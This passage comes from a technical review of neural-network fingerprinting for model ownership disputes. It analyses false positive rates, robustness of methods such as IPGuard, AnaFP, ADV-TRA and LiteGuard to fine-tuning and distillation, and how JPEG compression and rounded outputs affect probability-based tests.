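Suppose that 95% of independent models have a q of 0.05 and 5% have a q of 0.80, perhaps because they share a public ancestor with the original. With a threshold of 0.60 and 100 images, the owner flags almost all of the similar models and none of the others, for a false positive rate of about 5%. Using 10,000 images leaves that rate at 5%. But an owner who pooled all the answers and treated them as statistically independent would find an average match rate of 8.75% and wrongly conclude that 60 matches out of 100 were practically impossible.

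The ten VGG16 networks had the same architecture and training data, but their matching rates on the 100 single-step images ranged from 0.08 to 0.78. If q had been the same for all ten, their rates would have differed by at most about 0.2 by chance. In real tests, Godinot and colleagues found that most fingerprints stopped improving after 50 queries on one benchmark and 100 on another.

The same difficulty arises in research on language models. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to phrase its conclusions in secret sentence structures, then count how often a suspect model uses them. An unmarked model produced zero matches in 100 answers, which put an upper limit of 2.95% on its rate of accidental matches. Pooling the answers of three models, with zero matches in 300, would have lowered the limit to about 1%, but the researchers declined to do so. They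 calculate from the 2.95% limit that a threshold of 22 matches in 100 answers keeps the false positive rate at or below one in 1,000. But the calculation treats the answers as independent and applies the 2.95% limit to every unmarked model. Both assumptions could fail for a new model whose ordinary style resembles the secret structures.

### What zero false positives can rule out

The sample size for estimating a false positive rate is the number of independent models, whatever the number of queries. If the true rate is p, the probability of clearing all n models is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

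p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent models tested, none flagged | Highest rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

IPGuard flagged none of the 80 independent CIFAR-10 models as copies. If its true false positive rate were 3.7%, this would happen in one trial out of 20, so 3.7% is the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate. On ImageNet it flagged none of the ten independent models, which gives an upper bound of 26%. When no models are flagged, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number tested.

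The formula also holds if the owner sets the threshold just above the highest of the n scores, but not if the owner also uses those models to tune the fingerprint, as Cao and colleagues did when they chose k.

The formula also assumes that the tested models are a random sample of the suspects an owner will meet, which they are not. Leaving out just the ten random forests raises the limit on CIFAR-10 to 4.2%. A real suspect may be a commercial service with private data, a different architecture and a public pretrained network underneath. Testing more ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10 would not show how often such a service would match.

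Researchers who need more models sometimes save several from one training run. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) use snapshots of each network at different stages of training to reduce the computation needed to train a fingerprint. This works well for that purpose, but twenty snapshots of one network probably share most of its quirks, so they are little better than one model for estimating a false positive rate. Public models are a better source, and Yang and colleagues suggest using them for AnaFP to avoid training new ones.

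### Screening many services

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false accusations when copies are rare. Suppose that an owner tests 200 services, two of which run copies. The test recognises 94% of copies, the figure for IPGuard on pruned models, and flags 5% of independent models. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 copies | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 198 independent models | 9.9 | 188.1 |

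The owner accuses about 12 services, and about two of them run a copy. The probability that a flagged service runs a copy is 1.88 / 11.78, or 16%.

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.95% for half of the accusations to be right. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, the owner would need to test about 315 independent models with no false positives, far more than any of these trials included.

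A positive result is more conclusive if the owner already has good grounds for suspicion. Suppose a former employee took the model file to a competitor, and other evidence puts the probability that the competitor's service runs a copy at 50%. A positive result on the same test then raises that probability to 95%. A fingerprint is therefore much better at confirming a specific suspicion than at finding unknown copies.

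Testing the 12 flagged services again with the same images would not help. New images from the same method are of limited help, since a model that resembles the original is likely to match on them too. Trying several fingerprints and reporting any match raises the chance of flagging an independent model, which can reach 25% with five fingerprints that each have a 5% false-positive rate.

### Why independent models match

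One reason an independent model can pass is transfer, in which an adversarial example made with one network also misleads another. This happens often because the two networks have learned similar features. A fingerprint needs examples that transfer to copies but not to unrelated networks, which *GanFinger* (2023) describes as hard to find. Its method therefore uses unrelated networks while generating the images, to limit transfer to those networks.

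The single-step images show how much transfer depends on the method and the task. The table gives the highest matching rate among the independent models in each group that Cao and colleagues tested.

| Independent models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the original | 0.66 | 0.36 | not tested |
| VGG16 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

With IPGuard's images, which stay closer to the original's boundary, none of these rates exceeds 0.09. Rates are lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, probably in part because a second model that is misled could output many more wrong classes. The VGG16 result of 0.78 shows that an independent model can have a high rate even when its architecture differs from the original's.

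Shared training data may also be a cause, but its effect appears to be small. In the DeepJudge trials, some independent models were trained on the same data as the original and others on a separate half of the dataset. On ImageNet, the average distance between their output probabilities and the original's was 0.395 with the same data and 0.429 with separate data, while even the most heavily modified type of copy averaged 0.251. On the handwritten digits, the models trained on separate data were slightly closer to the original.

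Some target classes may also be easy to reach. A classifier might label almost any noisy image "frog". If the original does this too, and many of the fingerprint's images target "frog", an independent model could match on all of them for the same reason. Together, those matches would amount to only one piece of evidence. Choosing the least-likely class as the target and spreading targets over many classes should both help. The owner can also drop any target that the calibration models often return.

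### Two models from one public checkpoint

The most troublesome cause is probably a common ancestor. Many developers fine-tune a public pretrained network, called a checkpoint, for their own purposes. Suppose the owner and the operator both fine-tuned the same checkpoint, and neither had access to the other's model.

When the owner and the operator each fine-tune the same model published by a third party, the operator's model should count as independent in a dispute about copying, because the operator took nothing from the owner. But in the experiments on both AnaFP and LiteGuard, Yang and colleagues count only models trained from scratch as independent. The operator's model was neither trained from scratch nor derived from the owner's, so it fits neither the independent group nor the group of copies, and the false positive rates from those experiments do not cover it.

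Two developers who each lightly fine-tune the same checkpoint for the same classes may well produce models that match, because their boundaries could still agree in many places. IPGuard's matching rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.00 even after the researchers reset a copy's last layer and retrained the whole network, which suggests that this much training leaves the boundary largely in place. Longer training on different data would push the two developers' boundaries apart, but by how much is unclear.

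An owner who built on a public checkpoint can at least measure the problem. If the checkpoint uses the same classes, the owner can run the fingerprint images through it and discard any that receive the recorded label. Otherwise, the owner can fine-tune the checkpoint several times with different data and random seeds, and add the resulting models to the calibration pool. If these models have matching rates as high as those of known copies, no threshold will separate the two groups, and the owner needs a different fingerprint.

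## Does the test still recognise a copy that has been modified or retrained?

Current fingerprints recognise most copies that still contain the original's weights, even after long fine-tuning. They do much worse on distilled and extracted models, which are trained to reproduce the original's answers but have their own weights.

### What each change does to the boundary

According to the reasoning behind AnaFP's lower bound, a copy keeps the recorded label as long as every logit shifts by less than half the gap between the original's two highest logits. Modifications differ in how far and in which direction they shift the logits.

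Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantisation stores every weight with fewer bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and are rounded to 256 evenly spaced values, each changes by at most about 0.004. Neither pruning nor quantisation involves training images, so neither systematically moves the decision boundary towards or away from a fingerprint image.

During fine-tuning, the decision boundary stays roughly in place around the training images because the model must still classify them correctly. But the boundary can drift in the unusual regions where an owner places a fingerprint, since few training images lie there.

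Adversarial training is fine-tuning on a mix of ordinary images and adversarial examples with their correct labels. A developer may do this simply to make a classifier harder to fool. Training on cat photographs that the model had mistaken for dogs moves the boundary away from the cats, so the model then classifies a fingerprint image just past the old boundary as a cat.

Distillation is one of the hardest cases because the new network starts from random weights. It is trained only to match the original's outputs on the training images, and many different boundaries would do that. Extraction can be even harder because the person training the new model may receive only labels. From the label "cat" alone, they can't tell that an image lies near the boundary, as they could from outputs of 0.55 for cat and 0.45 for dog.

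In *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues mapped the class regions of CIFAR-10 classifiers on a plane through three photographs in the space of possible images. The original had three separate regions labeled "cat", and an adversarially trained copy had only one. Resetting the last layer and retraining the whole network erased most of the small regions. Even so, the copies' maps were more like the original's than an independent network's map was, although that network had the same architecture and training data.

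They also sent each model chains of altered images that cross several boundaries, and counted how many labels differed from the original's.

| CIFAR-10 model | Labels that differed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, or only the last layer retrained | 3–6% |
| Last layer reset, all layers retrained | 14% |
| 20–40% of weights removed | 4–6% |
| 80% of weights removed | 26% |
| Adversarially trained | 21–39% |
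| Independent | 71–79% |

These are averages for each kind of model, and the table includes no distilled copies.

### The AnaFP trial by kind of modification

Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP on CIFAR-10 with 120 derived copies, 20 of each of six kinds, and compared each kind with the same 120 independent models. The table gives the AUCs. Its last row shows a seventh kind, which was not among the 120 copies.

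| Modification | IPGuard | MarginFinger | AnaFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.741 | 0.658 | 0.979 |
| Adding noise to the weights, then fine-tuning | 0.679 | 0.586 | 0.978 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.638 | 0.989 |
| Adversarial training | 0.616 | 0.672 | 0.983 |
| Distillation | 0.559 | 0.554 | 0.756 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.596 | 0.543 | 0.689 |

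Every method easily recognised the pruned copies, probably because the researchers did not retrain them, which left the surviving weights identical to the original's. Fine-tuning was much more severe, running for 200 epochs (full passes through the training data), a third as many as the original's training. That may explain much of why IPGuard did worse than in its 2021 trial, where it separated copies from independent models perfectly.

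AnaFP's result for adversarial training is impressive because the pools it used to choose its inputs contained no adversarially trained copies, only fine-tuned and distilled ones. For distillation, however, IPGuard's 0.559 has a standard deviation of 0.105 between runs, so it could easily be no better than guessing, and AnaFP's 0.756 is too low to support an accusation.

On CIFAR-100, AnaFP scored at least 0.930 for every modification without distillation, but only 0.596 for distilled copies. The best of the seven methods in the trial scored 0.598 for distilled copies.

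The overall AUC therefore depends heavily on the mix of copies tested. Distilled models made up a sixth of the 120 copies. If they had made up half, AnaFP's AUC on CIFAR-10 would have been about 0.87 instead of 0.957.

Modifications with the same name, such as pruning, can also differ greatly in degree. In a separate CIFAR-100 trial by Yang and colleagues, IPGuard scored 0.990 for fine-tuned copies and 0.742 for pruned ones, whereas on CIFAR-10 the pruned copies scored higher. Godinot and colleagues' benchmark gives different figures again. An operator who tries to remove a fingerprint may damage it more than routine changes do.

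### Conferrable adversarial examples

An extracted model learns some of the original's mistakes. If the original calls certain foxes dogs, a model trained on its answers tends to do the same, while an independent model learns from the true labels.

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, built a fingerprint on this difference, which they published at a conference in 2021. They call an adversarial example conferrable if its wrong label carries over from the original to extracted models but not to independent ones. For a set of models M, an image x and a wrong class t, they define

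Transfer(M, x; t) = share of the models in M that label x as t

Confer(x; t) = Transfer(S, x; t) · (1 − Transfer(R, x; t))

where S is a set of extracted models and R a set of independent ones. If nine of ten extracted models label an image "dog" and four of ten independent models do too, the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

To find such images, the owner trains 18 models on the original's labels and 18 on the true labels. A share of labels has no useful gradient, so the search works with the average outputs of the two groups, S̄ and R̄. It combines them into one score per class, E = softmax(S̄ · (1 − R̄)), and alters an image x into x′ to minimise

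loss = −log max E_t(x′) − H(f(x), f(x′)) + H(f(x′), S̄(x′))

Here f gives the original's output probabilities, the maximum is over all classes t, and H is cross-entropy, which is large when two sets of probabilities disagree. The logarithm term falls when the extracted models give some class a high score and the independent models give it a low one. The middle term rewards a change in the original's answer, and the last term keeps the extracted models in agreement with the original.

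The owner keeps only images with a conferrability score of at least 0.95. With 18 extracted and 18 independent models, an image must transfer to every extracted model and to no independent one, because missing even one extracted model lowers the score to 0.944.

The images were less good at telling extracted models from independent ones when those models had not been used in the search. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.01, extracted models matched on 85% of the images and independent models on 42%. With a limit of 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. Independent models match so often partly because many of the images are shifted between similar classes, such as cat and dog, which other networks also confuse. The threshold therefore has to be high, and Lukas and colleagues set it between 63% and 87%, depending on the limit.

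With such a threshold, the method perfectly separated extracted CIFAR-10 models from independent ones in a small test. Its AUC was 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard, whose images had matched almost as often on queries to independent models (16.3%) as on queries to extracted ones (17.6%). The conferrable images also worked when the extracted model had a different architecture from the original or was trained on images from a different dataset.

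The fingerprints failed on extracted models trained adversarially from the start, which matched the original on only 15% of the images. They also failed on some extracted models that started from a public pretrained network. Such a model exceeded 80% accuracy after a single pass through the data, and the researchers suspect that this was too little training for it to pick up the original's quirks.

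Conferrable examples had weaker results in a later trial by Xu and colleagues in 2024. Their AUCs were 0.80 on CIFAR-10, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.76 on ImageNet, though the copies were fine-tuned, pruned or adversarially trained rather than extracted. The 2026 trials of AnaFP, IrisFP and LiteGuard did not include conferrable examples, so there is no recent comparison on distilled models.

### Universal perturbations

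Training 36 networks to make one fingerprint takes a lot of computation. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* and proposed adding the same pattern of pixel changes to every image. This pattern, v, is called a universal adversarial perturbation, and it changes the model's label for almost any image.

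A model has many such patterns, and they lie in a small subspace of image space that contains most of the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary. The patterns therefore reflect the boundary as a whole, while an ordinary adversarial example reflects only one spot on it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the subspaces of independent models differed from the original's about three times as much as those of extracted models did.

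The owner cannot compute the suspect's own patterns without its weights. Instead, the owner adds the original's pattern to n images and records the suspect's output probabilities with and without it:

F(f) = [f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(xₙ), f(xₙ + v)]

If the pattern also works on the suspect, the suspect assigns a sharply lower probability to each image's usual class. Peng and colleagues used 100 images, one from each of 100 clusters of training images. They clustered the images by the original's last-layer values to cover many parts of the boundary.

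On CIFAR-10 this produces 2,000 probabilities per model, which a neural network called an encoder turns into a short vector. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The researchers trained the encoder with contrastive learning on five extracted and five independent models, so that the vectors of extracted models align with the original's and those of independent models point elsewhere. To get more training examples, they made 200 versions of each fingerprint by replacing its images with similar ones.

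Extracted CIFAR-10 models had an average similarity of about 0.99 to the original, while independent ones had between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on the architecture. The AUC for telling extracted models from independent ones was 1.0 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.83, 0.75 and 0.61 for IPGuard on the same three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the extracted models' similarity stayed above 0.88 after fine-tuning, after pruning 20 to 60% of their weights, and after conversion to 8-bit weights. Long adversarial training eventually reduced their similarity to the level of independent models, but it also lowered their performance by 17 points.

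The paper reports a confidence above 99.99% from only 20 fingerprints, but this figure comes from a t-test of whether the suspect's average similarity is higher than the average for independent models. Roughly half of all independent models are also above that average, so with enough fingerprints the same test would flag many of them as copies.

In the 2024 re-test by Xu and colleagues, universal perturbations had AUCs of 0.91 on CIFAR-10, 0.92 on CIFAR-100 and 0.85 on ImageNet. In the 2026 AnaFP trial, their AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.850 overall and 0.679 for distilled copies. Yang and colleagues scored suspects by matching rate in that trial, so they may have left out the method's trained encoder, which would put the method at a disadvantage.

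### ADV-TRA's chains of images

A single fingerprint image stops matching as soon as the boundary moves past it. Xu and colleagues' method, ADV-TRA, uses chains of images that lead from one class into the next, called adversarial trajectories. Each image is made from the previous one by a gradient-sign step towards the next class. The search adjusts the step sizes until the chain crosses the boundary after a fixed number of steps. The target length for each step is 90% of the one before, so the images lie closer together near the boundary. The chain then continues the same distance into the new class, using the same step sizes in reverse order, and from there moves towards another class.

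Suppose a chain has three images on the cat side and three on the dog side. If fine-tuning moves the boundary past one of them, only one of the six labels changes. ADV-TRA counts a chain as a match if fewer than half of its labels change, and the suspect's score is the share of chains that match.

In the 2024 trial on CIFAR-10, derived copies matched on an average of 61 to 96% of chains, depending on the kind of copy, while independent models matched on 12 to 14%. The AUC was 1.0 on both CIFAR collections and 0.96 on ImageNet. For extracted models, Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of copies found with the share of accusations that are correct. On CIFAR-100, ADV-TRA scored 0.90 and 0.93 with two extraction methods, but only 0.67 with a third that used labels alone and no real images.

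However, chains need many more queries. With the published settings for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a chain that visits ten classes has 40 images, so 100 chains require 4,000 queries, while IPGuard needs 100. Some of ADV-TRA's advantage may come from this difference. When Geng and colleagues limited every method to 200 queries in the IrisFP trial, ADV-TRA's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.799. Yang and colleagues measured 0.878 in their own trial.

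The two 2026 trials got very different results for adversarial training. Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.742 for ADV-TRA on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 copies, while Geng and colleagues report 0.025. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that independent models nearly always scored higher than the copies. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training made the copies resistant to alterations that still mislead some ordinary networks. The copies would then match the original less often than independent models do, so no minimum matching rate could pick them out.

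IrisFP reached an AUC of 0.929 on those copies. But its AUC for adversarially trained copies was 0.758 on CIFAR-100 and 0.545 on Tiny-ImageNet, even though its reference models included such copies.

### LiteGuard's trained verifiers

LiteGuard, from March 2026, learns both the test images and the way to read the answers. Yang and colleagues pair each image with a small verifier that computes

v(y) = σ(w · y)

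Here y is the suspect's list of output probabilities, w is a list of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the image and the weights together so that the score is close to 1 for the original and its copies and close to 0 for independent models. The final score is the average over 100 pairs of images and weights.

Suppose one verifier has weights of −1 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for fox. A suspect that returns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for those classes gets a score of σ(0.6), or 0.65. One that returns 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 gets σ(−0.7), or 0.33. Both suspects label the image "cat", so it would count the same towards each one's matching rate.

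An earlier method, MetaV, feeds the answers to all the images into one large verifier and trains the images and verifier together. Such a system tends to memorise the models it learns from when there are few of them. LiteGuard trains each pair of image and verifier separately. For a small colour image and 100 classes, training adjusts only 3,072 pixel values and 100 weights at a time.

The main experiments used only two fully trained networks, the original and one independent model. To add variety, the researchers included snapshots of both, saved every 20 epochs from epoch 400 to epoch 600. They then tested the result on 91 other copies, including the original, and 100 new independent models.

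On CIFAR-100, LiteGuard had an AUC of 0.936, compared with 0.845 for ADV-TRA, 0.752 for universal perturbations, 0.708 for IPGuard and 0.676 for MetaV. The comparison is a little uneven, because LiteGuard uses all the output probabilities while IPGuard uses only labels, and MetaV was designed for a much larger collection of models. LiteGuard scored 0.996 for fine-tuning, 0.980 for adversarial fine-tuning and 0.955 for pruning, but only 0.786 for distillation.

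The table compares the AUCs for distilled copies alone. A dash means that the trial did not include the method.

| Method | AnaFP trial, CIFAR-10 | AnaFP trial, CIFAR-100 | LiteGuard trial, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 0.559 | 0.461 | 0.581 |
| Universal perturbations | 0.679 | 0.598 | 0.703 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.660 | 0.561 | 0.816 |
| AnaFP | 0.756 | 0.596 | – |
| LiteGuard | – | – | 0.786 |

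ADV-TRA beats LiteGuard here but drops to 0.561 in the other CIFAR-100 trial, so the distillation method seems to matter as much as the fingerprint. Geng and colleagues report 0.927 for IrisFP on distilled CIFAR-100 copies, the best result so far. It is unknown whether IrisFP would do as well on the copies that AnaFP failed to recognise.

### Would a match in probabilities survive?

Sano and colleagues expect their 2025 probability test to recognise lightly retrained or pruned copies but have not shown this. In the earlier example of a model that gives cat a probability of 0.70 and dog 0.30, a small shift in the logits changed the probabilities but not the label, which depends only on which logit is higher. Larger shifts have these effects:

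| Rise in dog's logit relative to cat's | Probability of dog | Probability error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0 | cat |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.38 | cat |
| 0.8 | 0.488 | 0.63 | cat |
| 1.0 | 0.538 | 0.79 | dog |

The label stays the same in the first three rows while the error climbs to 0.63. An unchanged label is weak evidence of copying in this test, because most unrelated models also label a slightly altered cat photograph "cat". In IPGuard, a modified copy has to keep the wrong label, which few independent models share.

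A target probability near 1 would be much steadier than a lower one. If the target class's logit rises by a small amount δ relative to the other class's, a probability p rises by a fraction of about (1 − p)δ. A rise of 0.1 increases a probability of 0.30 by about 7% and one of 0.95 by about 0.5%. But with a target near 1, the model would mislabel the image, and a correct label helps to hide the test from the operator.

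A looser threshold might be enough to recognise a lightly modified copy. Unrelated models had average errors near 1, so an owner could try accepting errors up to 0.5. In the example, the gap between the two logits could then shift by about 0.65 in either direction. How much fine-tuning this allows is hard to predict, because logits can change steeply around adversarial images. If the gap grows by 20 per unit of distance, moving the boundary by only 0.03 units shifts the gap by 0.6.

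LiteGuard and universal perturbations also use probabilities and still recognise most fine-tuned and pruned models, so the probability error may too. But both methods train their comparison on several models and can learn which shifts to ignore, whereas the probability error measures the distance from one fixed number. Even a loose version of the test would probably miss a distilled copy, because its weights are trained separately and Sano and colleagues' alterations had almost no effect on separately trained networks.

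## What if the service compresses its inputs or hides its probabilities?

An operator can disrupt a fingerprint match without changing the stolen weights, by altering images before they reach the model or by returning only part of its output. This can happen unintentionally, since a service may recompress every upload to save space, and many services return scores for only a few classes. In *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2023) treat input processing as part of the model, because a network that compresses its inputs looks to an outside observer like a slightly different classifier. They also noted that no earlier fingerprinting paper had considered a defence that cleans the inputs before classification.

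### What JPEG compression removes

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number and rounds the result to a whole number. Lowering the quality setting, which goes up to 100, makes the divisors larger, especially for fine patterns, which people barely notice. *Shield* (2018), which proposes JPEG as a defence against adversarial examples, explains that adversarial alterations tend to add fine patterns, which the rounding can remove.

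Suppose a fine pattern in a cat photograph has a strength of 3, and compression divides it by 20 and rounds the result, 0.15, to 0. If an alteration raises the strength to 7, the result is 0.35, which also rounds to 0, so the alteration is lost. If it raises the strength to 11, the result is 0.55, which rounds to 1, and decoding the file gives a strength of 20 instead of the intended 11. Either error can move the classifier's probability away from the value the owner tuned it to.

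In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested compression at quality 75 on adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs. Changing each pixel value by one brightness level lowered the average probability of the original label from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compression raised it back to just over 0.4. With changes of five or ten levels, compression hardly helped. The researchers also shuffled the positions of the pixel changes that JPEG had made and added them to the altered images. This did not restore the labels, so added noise alone cannot explain the effect. They wrote that they did not yet understand the cause.

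Compression can defeat a probability test by reversing only part of the adversarial change, because the owner needs an output of 0.30, not just a wrong label. Even high-quality compression may do this. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), the success of adversarial images dropped most steeply when uncompressed images were saved at quality 100.

Sano and colleagues tested their original method, I-FDGSM, with a target probability of 0.30 and compression quality settings from 95 down to 70. The average error was about 0.97 when the suspect was the original network and between 0.99 and 1.00 when it was a ResNet50 with different weights. At an error of 0.97, the exact copy returned a probability of only about 0.009 for the target class, so compression had made it look almost like an independent model.

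### Compressing the image during the search

Their remedy, I-FDGSM-AJ (for "against JPEG"), adds compression to each step of the search:

1. Alter the uncompressed image by one I-FDGSM step, using its gradients.
2. Compress a temporary copy at a chosen quality, q_gen, and record the original's probabilities for that copy.
3. Use these probabilities to adjust the weights of the two classes and the step size, as in I-FDGSM.
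4. Discard the temporary copy and continue from the uncompressed image.

Compression therefore affects how strongly the search perturbs the image, but the direction of the perturbation still comes from the uncompressed image. Taking gradients directly through the compression would not work. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

For example, the probability of "dog" might be 0.60 for the uncompressed image but only 0.12 for the compressed copy. I-FDGSM would lower the probability, since 0.60 is above the target of 0.30. I-FDGSM-AJ would keep raising it, perhaps until it reaches 0.90 for the uncompressed image and 0.30 for the compressed copy. If a service compresses less than the owner expected, it will return too high a probability and may label the cat photograph "dog", which could alert the operator.

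Sano and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 100 images and a single round of compression. When q_gen equalled the actual quality, the average output was about 0.30 and the average error was about 0. Milder compression than expected raised the output above 0.30, and harsher compression lowered it below 0.30.

An owner who sends JPEG files knows their quality, so q_gen is easy to choose if the service uses the files as they arrive. If the service compresses them again, the lower of the two qualities has most of the influence. With q_gen at 80, the error stayed near zero when both qualities were above 80 and at least one was close to 80. But the two rounds of compression interact, and the best q_gen doesn't always equal either quality, even when the owner knows both.

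### Estimating an unknown quality

When the service's quality setting is unknown, Sano and colleagues use the suspect's answers to find a suitable q_gen. The owner makes a set of images at a starting value, sends them and averages the signed errors:

signed error = (target probability − suspect's output) / target probability

If the average is positive, the outputs are too low, so the owner lowers q_gen by 5 to strengthen the alterations. Otherwise, the owner raises it by 5. The researchers allowed up to ten rounds of adjustment.

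If the best value were 77 and the search started at 90, it would go through 85 and 80 to 75, then keep alternating between 80 and 75, because the algorithm as written moves after every round. An owner would do better to keep the value that gave the smallest error. The researchers point out that smaller steps would also help.

In the trial with unknown settings, the average error for the original network was below 0.5 in every combination except one. It was 0.79 when the owner sent images at quality 85 and the service recompressed them at 70. In that case, the search had reached its minimum of 70 for q_gen, and Sano and colleagues suggest that allowing lower values might reduce the error.

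For a different model, the error stayed close to 1 throughout. This is reassuring because a positive error lowers q_gen, which strengthens the alterations, and even the stronger alterations had little effect on that model. But the paper names only one different model, the ResNet50 with newer weights. Lowering the limit would permit still stronger alterations, which may transfer more easily to independent models, as they did in Lukas and colleagues' trial of conferrable examples. An owner who lowers the limit should therefore measure the errors of independent models again.

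### What the remedy costs

Accepting relative errors up to 0.5 makes the test much less exact. With a target of 0.30, it accepts any output from 0.15 to 0.45, a range 100 times as wide as the 0.2985 to 0.3015 within which I-FDGSM tunes the original's output. Accepting the worst case of 0.79 as well would lower the minimum to 0.063. Most unrelated ImageNet models would return far less than that for a random wrong class, so the test may still separate copies from independent models. However, it can no longer establish that the weights are identical, because a lightly fine-tuned copy could produce the same errors.

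The signed average creates another problem, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the suspect returns 0.05 for one image and 0.55 for another, the signed errors are +0.83 and −0.83. Their average is zero, although neither output is close to 0.30. When every image has the same target, the average reduces to

average signed error = 1 − average output / target probability

An average error below 0.5 therefore shows only that the average output exceeded 0.15. An independent model that returned 0.95 for a third of the images and 0 for the rest would have an average signed error of about −0.06 and could pass as an exact copy.

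Cancellation between positive and negative errors cannot explain the results near 1 for the different model. Probabilities cannot be negative, so a signed error never exceeds 1, and an average close to 1 requires nearly every output to be close to 0. The low averages for copies need checking, because cancellation could produce them. The signed average can help choose the direction of the next adjustment, but the verdict should be based on absolute errors, as in Sano and colleagues' earlier paper, or on the number of images with a small error.

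Adjusting q_gen also gives an independent model more chances to match, just as trying several fingerprints would. To estimate the false positive rate, the owner should therefore run the entire procedure, including the adjustment, on each independent model. The final test should use new images, since the owner has already tuned q_gen to get a good result on the old ones.

The adjustment also takes many queries. Ten rounds of 100 images require 1,000 queries before the final test begins. If the owner sends the same photographs each time, altered by different amounts, the operator may notice the repetition.

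Another approach, which Sano and colleagues did not try, may need fewer queries. The owner could send the service only one set of images, then compress the same images at each plausible quality and run them through the original. If the suspect is an exact copy and the owner reproduces the service's compression correctly, the original's answers at one of those qualities should closely match all 100 of the suspect's. This could restore a much stricter criterion. When setting the threshold, the owner would still have to pick the best-fitting quality for each independent model, as for the suspect.

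Both approaches assume that the service always uses the same JPEG quality. *Shield*'s defence picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random for each block, so the same image can produce different outputs each time. *Evaluation of Robustness and Verification Capability of Soft-Label-Controlled Model Fingerprints* (Katakai, Takemoto and colleagues, 2026) proposes making fingerprints that withstand JPEG combined with another kind of preprocessing. It uses expectation over transformation, which optimises an image's average result over many randomly chosen transformations. Sano and colleagues leave resizing and other file formats, such as WebP, to future work.

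### Rounded probabilities

Services differ widely in how precisely they report probabilities. In 2016, BigML returned five decimal places and Amazon 16 significant digits, according to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which discusses rounding as a defence against model extraction. But in *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimal places did not hinder extraction, and rounding to one weakened it without stopping it.

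For the probability test, one decimal is coarse. The table shows some possible answers.

| Suspect | Target | Actual output | Returned output | Error before rounding | Error after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact copy | 0.15 | 0.151 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Derived copy | 0.30 | 0.342 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Derived copy | 0.30 | 0.362 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
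| Independent model | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The test can still pick out the independent model, but it can no longer reliably distinguish an exact copy from a derived one. With a target of 0.30, every output between 0.25 and 0.35 appears to match exactly. With a target of 0.15, even an exact copy has an error of 0.33, whichever way the service rounds. Three of the seven targets in Sano and colleagues' first experiments (0.15, 0.25 and 0.35) would have this problem. An owner who knows about the rounding can use 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 instead.

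The owner can also recover some precision by placing targets on either side of a rounding threshold. An exact copy should return 0.2 for a target of 0.24 and 0.3 for a target of 0.26. A derived copy whose outputs are all 0.03 higher would return 0.3 for both. Many such pairs could reveal small differences that a single rounded answer hides, provided the images reach the model unchanged.

### Short lists of classes

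*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate attacks on models behind a service, says that most real services return scores for only the few most likely classes. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) gives the examples of Google Vision, which returns the top ten, and Clarifai, which returns the top 20.

Returning only the top few classes and their probabilities hardly affects plain I-FDGSM images if they arrive uncompressed. The correct class and the target class share nearly all the probability, so an exact copy should list the target class second. If an independent model's list omits the target class, the listed probabilities still limit how high the target's probability can be. Suppose the target class is dog, with an intended probability of 0.30, and the service returns 0.90 for cat and 0.06 for fox. At most 0.04 remains for dog, so the relative error is between 0.87 and 1.

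This calculation fails if the service rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) raises this problem for language models. For example, if the probabilities are 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for fox, a service that lists only the top two would report 0.67 for cat and 0.33 for dog. An owner who knows the rule can rescale the original's output in the same way before comparing.

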